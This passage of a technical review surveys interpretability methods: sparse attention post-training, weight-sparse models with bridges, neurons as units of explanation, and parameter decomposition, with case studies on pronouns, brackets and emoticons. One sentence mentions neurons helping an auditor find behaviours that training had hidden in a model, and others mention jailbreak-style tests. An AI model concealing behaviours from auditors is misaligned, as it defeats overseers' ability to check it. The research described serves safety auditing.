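Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule was about six times higher in the sparse model, but about 90% of that model's nonzero weights still had none. The study covered only MLP weights, and it explains when a weight matters but not what the weight computes.

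### Making attention sparse after training

Weight-sparse models have to be trained from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* starts with an existing model and removes most of its attention connections. Each attention head has a gate for every pair of token positions. The query and key determine the probability that the gate opens, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss at or below a limit. It puts more emphasis on closing gates when the loss is under the limit and on prediction when the loss is over it.

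The researchers applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo, with 7 billion:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections remaining | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits. Raising the loss by 0.04 is roughly like lowering the probability of the correct next token from 50% to 48%. OLMo also kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks.

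The circuits became smaller too. To account for 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task, the researchers needed 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between positions.

Sparse attention also makes it easier to find which heads carry an edge in an attribution graph. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and made graphs for "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80% of the connection from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Finding the heads for a whole graph took minutes instead of hours. The researchers didn't repeat this on OLMo because training a cross-layer transcoder for it would have required too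 much compute.

### Which model does the explanation describe?

Training a dictionary to have fewer connections leaves the original model unchanged, but the resulting simplicity may come from the dictionary rather than the model. In cross-layer transcoders, for example, a training penalty can collapse several steps into one. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that researchers can't verify that learned features are genuine without knowing the model's true features.

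Farnik and colleagues' tests with random weights and larger changes make this less worrying for Jacobian autoencoders, but they covered only single MLP layers. A dictionary that spans many layers would need similar tests to check that, when it shows no connection between two features, changing one in the original model does not directly affect the other.

A weight-sparse model doesn't have this problem, since its remaining weights are the ones it uses. But it is a different model from the one people want to understand. Developers could solve this by deploying the sparse model. That is conceivable for models with sparse attention, which barely reduces capability, although their MLP layers would remain as hard to interpret as before. It seems unrealistic for weight-sparse models, given how much compute they need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists unstable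 training as another major limitation.

Gao and colleagues have tried to connect a weight-sparse model to an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. During training, they switch from one model to the other partway through the computation and penalise any difference from the dense model's predictions.

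The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model, using the task of closing quoted text. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one. They then translated the change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a similar test, they tried to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon instead of starting a new line. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

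These early results suggest that some signals in the sparse model have counterparts in the dense one, but they don't show that both models compute those signals in the same way. Bridging a whole frontier model would take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

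## Graphs built from a model's own neurons and weights

Weight-sparse models have readable neurons because of how researchers trained them. Two other lines of work build graphs from ordinary models, one using their neurons and the other using their weights. Neither replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder, so their graphs don't have the error nodes that a transcoder introduces.

### Neurons as nodes

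In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried using neurons as nodes and found that neurons did worse than transcoder features on their measures. To limit the number of neurons, they kept only those whose activations passed a threshold. But how strongly a neuron activates may not reflect how much it affects the answer. Arora and colleagues object that the study did not report results from running the same tracing algorithm on neurons instead of transcoder features, which would be a more direct comparison.

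Their own study compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, on a task that requires choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked the nodes by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. A good circuit preserves the model's preference for the correct verb form. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's nodes to their average activations and leaving the others unchanged, which should remove the preference.

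Earlier comparisons had mostly used the numbers in an MLP layer's output, each of which is a sum of contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before this sum and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training. Nothing similar encourages features to line up with individual numbers in the layer's output.

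Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. Switching from integrated gradients to relevance propagation closed that gap, and about 200 neurons then preserved the preference almost perfectly. Neurons also did well without a contrasting sentence, which is useful because most behaviours don't come with matched pairs of prompts.

Edges were harder to reduce than nodes. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the preference. That is far too many edges for a person to read.

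Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. They found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, although the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each group.

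One neuron in the "say a capital" group responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. For most of these questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

These results suggest that neurons can match sparse autoencoder features as nodes. The experiments on verbs did not include cross-layer transcoders, so the results don't show how neurons compare with them.

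### What strong activations mean

A small circuit is of little use if nobody can say what its neurons do, and the older evidence on this was discouraging. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata now reports very different figures for Qwen3-32B. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata examines these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

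The exact share depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several meanings got them by spreading to related meanings during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think it combined unrelated things.

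Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested these ideas more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

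They then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Under this approach, whether a neuron has one meaning depends mainly on its role in the computation, and less on how similar the texts that activate it are.

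AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. Given the description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test is fairly easy because the passages that did not activate the neuron were random text. In a harder test, the language model estimated the neuron's activation on each token where it fires strongly. Replacing the real activations with these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

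*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks instead at neurons' outputs. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it, and an automated description of those texts doesn't mention John, but its output does the same thing in both cases.

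In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different prompts. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

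The newer studies therefore disagree with the earlier work partly because they measure different things. Earlier researchers checked whether all the texts that activate a neuron have something in common, and Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were. The newer studies select neurons by their effect on an answer, give most weight to strong activations, or measure what a neuron contributes to the output. The same neuron can do badly on the older measures and well on the newer ones.

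### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test keeps only the most active neurons on each token and finds how many a model needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

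| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when the count includes the neurons in its shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. The share of neurons kept under their rule then rises from about 8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are instead selected from a single pool, the model needs 12% of them.

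The router may also make neurons look more specialised, because each expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups. This check has not yet been run on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

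These counts are hard to compare with the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits because the tasks differ. Choosing between "is" and "are" leaves most of a model's abilities unused, so most neurons can stay at their average values. Preserving the model's predictions on general text requires far more of those abilities. The largest transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model used only 88 features per token, but its replacement model often disagreed with the original. A fair comparison would use the same task and require the same accuracy.

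Another objection concerns the texts researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that safety researchers need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations, and asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results came from. The post suggests testing the explanations on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, and on attempts to bypass its safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

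Some early evidence suggests that neurons are useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that single neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Since neurons require no extra training, performing only as well as a dictionary would still be a reason to try them first.

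### Splitting weights into components

Neurons describe only the MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues split up the weights instead, which lets them treat attention and MLP layers in the same way. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix that reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. Given an input x, it outputs (v · x)u. This resembles a transcoder feature without a threshold. There can be more components than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms whose directions overlap. Training keeps the remainder Δ small.

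A separate neural network reads the model's activity and assigns each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. The importance limits how far the researchers may weaken the component. They multiply each component by a number m, where

g ≤ m ≤ 1.

A component with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength. For a component with an importance of 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1, and the model's predictions should barely change.

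The predictions should also hold under every combination of these values, not just when all unimportant components are removed together. Suppose component A adds 3 to a logit and component B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that only removed them together. But removing only A lowers the logit by 3, so VPD has to mark both as important.

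Trying every combination would take too long, so training uses two kinds of sample. The first has random values of m. The second is adversarial, and uses the gradient to adjust the values step by step so that the predictions move as far as possible from the original model's. Training then changes the components and importances to bring the predictions closer to the original model's.

Two penalties keep the explanation simple. One adds up the importances, so that each token uses few components. The other discourages components that are important on many tokens, because such a component may be several mechanisms joined together. If a component has an importance of 1 on n tokens in a batch and 0 on the rest, this second penalty is proportional to

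n × log₂(1 + n).

Suppose two mechanisms are each needed on three tokens, with no overlap. A single component that combines them is important on six tokens, so its second penalty is 6 × log₂ 7, or about 16.8. For two separate components, the second penalty totals 2 × 3 × log₂ 4 = 12. The first penalty is the same in both cases, so only the second favours separating them. Even with the second penalty, some components still seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when v · x was positive and the other when it was negative, much like the two poles of a neuron.

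VPD developed from two earlier methods, first attribution-based parameter decomposition and then stochastic parameter decomposition. The second method scaled better and already used rank-one components and random ablations, but researchers had applied it only to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 Small. VPD mainly adds the adversary and the penalty on frequent use.

### Results on a small language model

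Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, each token position needed 205 components, or about 2% of those still in use.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the components at full strength and no remainder. Keeping only the components with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. Those components therefore miss a noticeable part of what the model learned.

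The researchers compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. They counted active parts in three ways, because a component and a transcoder feature contain different numbers of weights. VPD had a lower loss for a given number of active parts by all three counts. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained all the methods on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its performance depended less on whether the test used the training objective.

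To compare interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a component, along with one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders once they ignored importances below 0.1. It did better than transcoders trained on the model's final predictions.

The adversary remains a problem. The table shows the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after an attack on its supposedly unimportant components. A value of 0 means the predictions match.

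| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With enough steps, the adversary finds combinations that ruin the predictions without touching anything that VPD labels as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, but they think much more is achievable. They haven't yet shown that the method works on larger models.

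### Attention components that span heads

A layer's query and key matrices each contain the corresponding matrices of all its heads, so a single component can affect several heads, and most of the model's attention components do.

The clearest example is attention to the previous token. VPD identified a pair of components, one for queries and one for keys, that produces attention to recent tokens in several heads of the model's second attention layer. Researchers usually assign this behaviour to one "previous token head", and one head in that layer fits the description. The query and key components are both important on more than 96% of tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally had it. Removing any other query component had no visible effect on this pattern.

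The same query component also works with a key component for punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. Together they make different heads attend to earlier boundaries at different distances, which may help the model close brackets or continue a list.

Another query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mainly when the verb follows "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", because two key components respond to those words. The resulting detector is crude, so a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

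These components divide an attention score into pairs, as Kamath and colleagues did with features, but these pairs come from the model's weights and can cover several heads at once. A researcher therefore doesn't need to discover separately that the heads are doing the same job.

### The princess and the bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues trace a prediction through the whole model by building attribution graphs with components as nodes. The weight of an edge is the product of the source's activation, the gradient of the target with respect to the source, and the source's importance. They block the gradient at all other components, so each edge measures only the source's direct effect on the target.

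Even a short prompt involves hundreds of components, so they prune the graph for one prediction. They keep the components fixed and retrain only the importances to preserve the probability of one chosen token. Pruning with an adversary gives very different results from pruning without one.

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Pruning without an adversary leaves six components in two paths. One path begins at "princess", and attention carries information about the word's gender to the next position. The other begins at "lost" and promotes the kind of pronoun that often follows such a verb. The same six components also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

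With an adversary, pruning leaves 150 components. The table shows the probability of the correct pronoun when only the graph's components remain and when an adversary chooses how much of the others to keep:

| Prompt and pruning method | Components | Only the graph's components | Adversary controls the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, no adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Princess, with adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
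| Prince, with adversary | 160 | 1.000 | 0.383 |

The six components are enough to produce "her", but they can't counteract other parts of the model that promote different words. The small graph leaves out whatever normally counteracts them. It also gives "her" a higher probability than the original model does, another sign that it describes an easier computation.

The larger graphs for "princess" and "prince" share 95 components at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost". The "prince" graph lacks the components that carry femaleness. When the researchers ran the "princess" prompt with only the six components from a small "prince" graph, the model wrote "his". This suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

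The other case study is the text "< u , v", which the model continues with ">" at a probability of 0.547. The graph has 158 components with an adversary and 14 without. Two components in the later MLP layers specifically promote the closing angle bracket. Removing both from the original model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.046 and made other closing symbols more likely. The model still seemed to represent that something was open, but no longer which symbol would close it.

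Information about the opening bracket reaches the last position through attention in two steps. The second attention layer brings some of this information forward by attending generally to recent tokens and boundaries. That information then helps trigger a query in the third layer that specifically matches opening symbols.

The bracket case also shows how a lenient test can hide an important step. Removing the second layer's attention outputs at the last position from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. But when all the components outside the graph were already off, removing those of the outputs that were in the graph left the probability at almost 1. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that this layer didn't matter.

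Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, since most studies remove everything outside a circuit in one fixed way. Arora and colleagues did this with their 200-neuron circuits, setting all other neurons to their average values. The 200 neurons may be enough to choose the right verb, but the model may also use others. Testing neuron circuits adversarially would show how much of their small size depends on the way the other neurons were removed. The VPD graphs are more robust but larger and harder to read, and the researchers did not try to understand all 150 components.

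### Editing a single component

If a component is part of how a model works, changing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six components in the third MLP layer that activate on the first character of an emoticon but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They replaced the output vector u of one of these components with a vector that raises the logit of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

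For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix, to make the same change with as few side effects as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

The researchers say they picked this example because the model had components devoted almost entirely to emoticons. They used the first editing method they thought of, and a better output vector might cause fewer side effects. For now, editing a component by hand seems most useful when a developer has few labelled examples or wants to know exactly what the edit changes.
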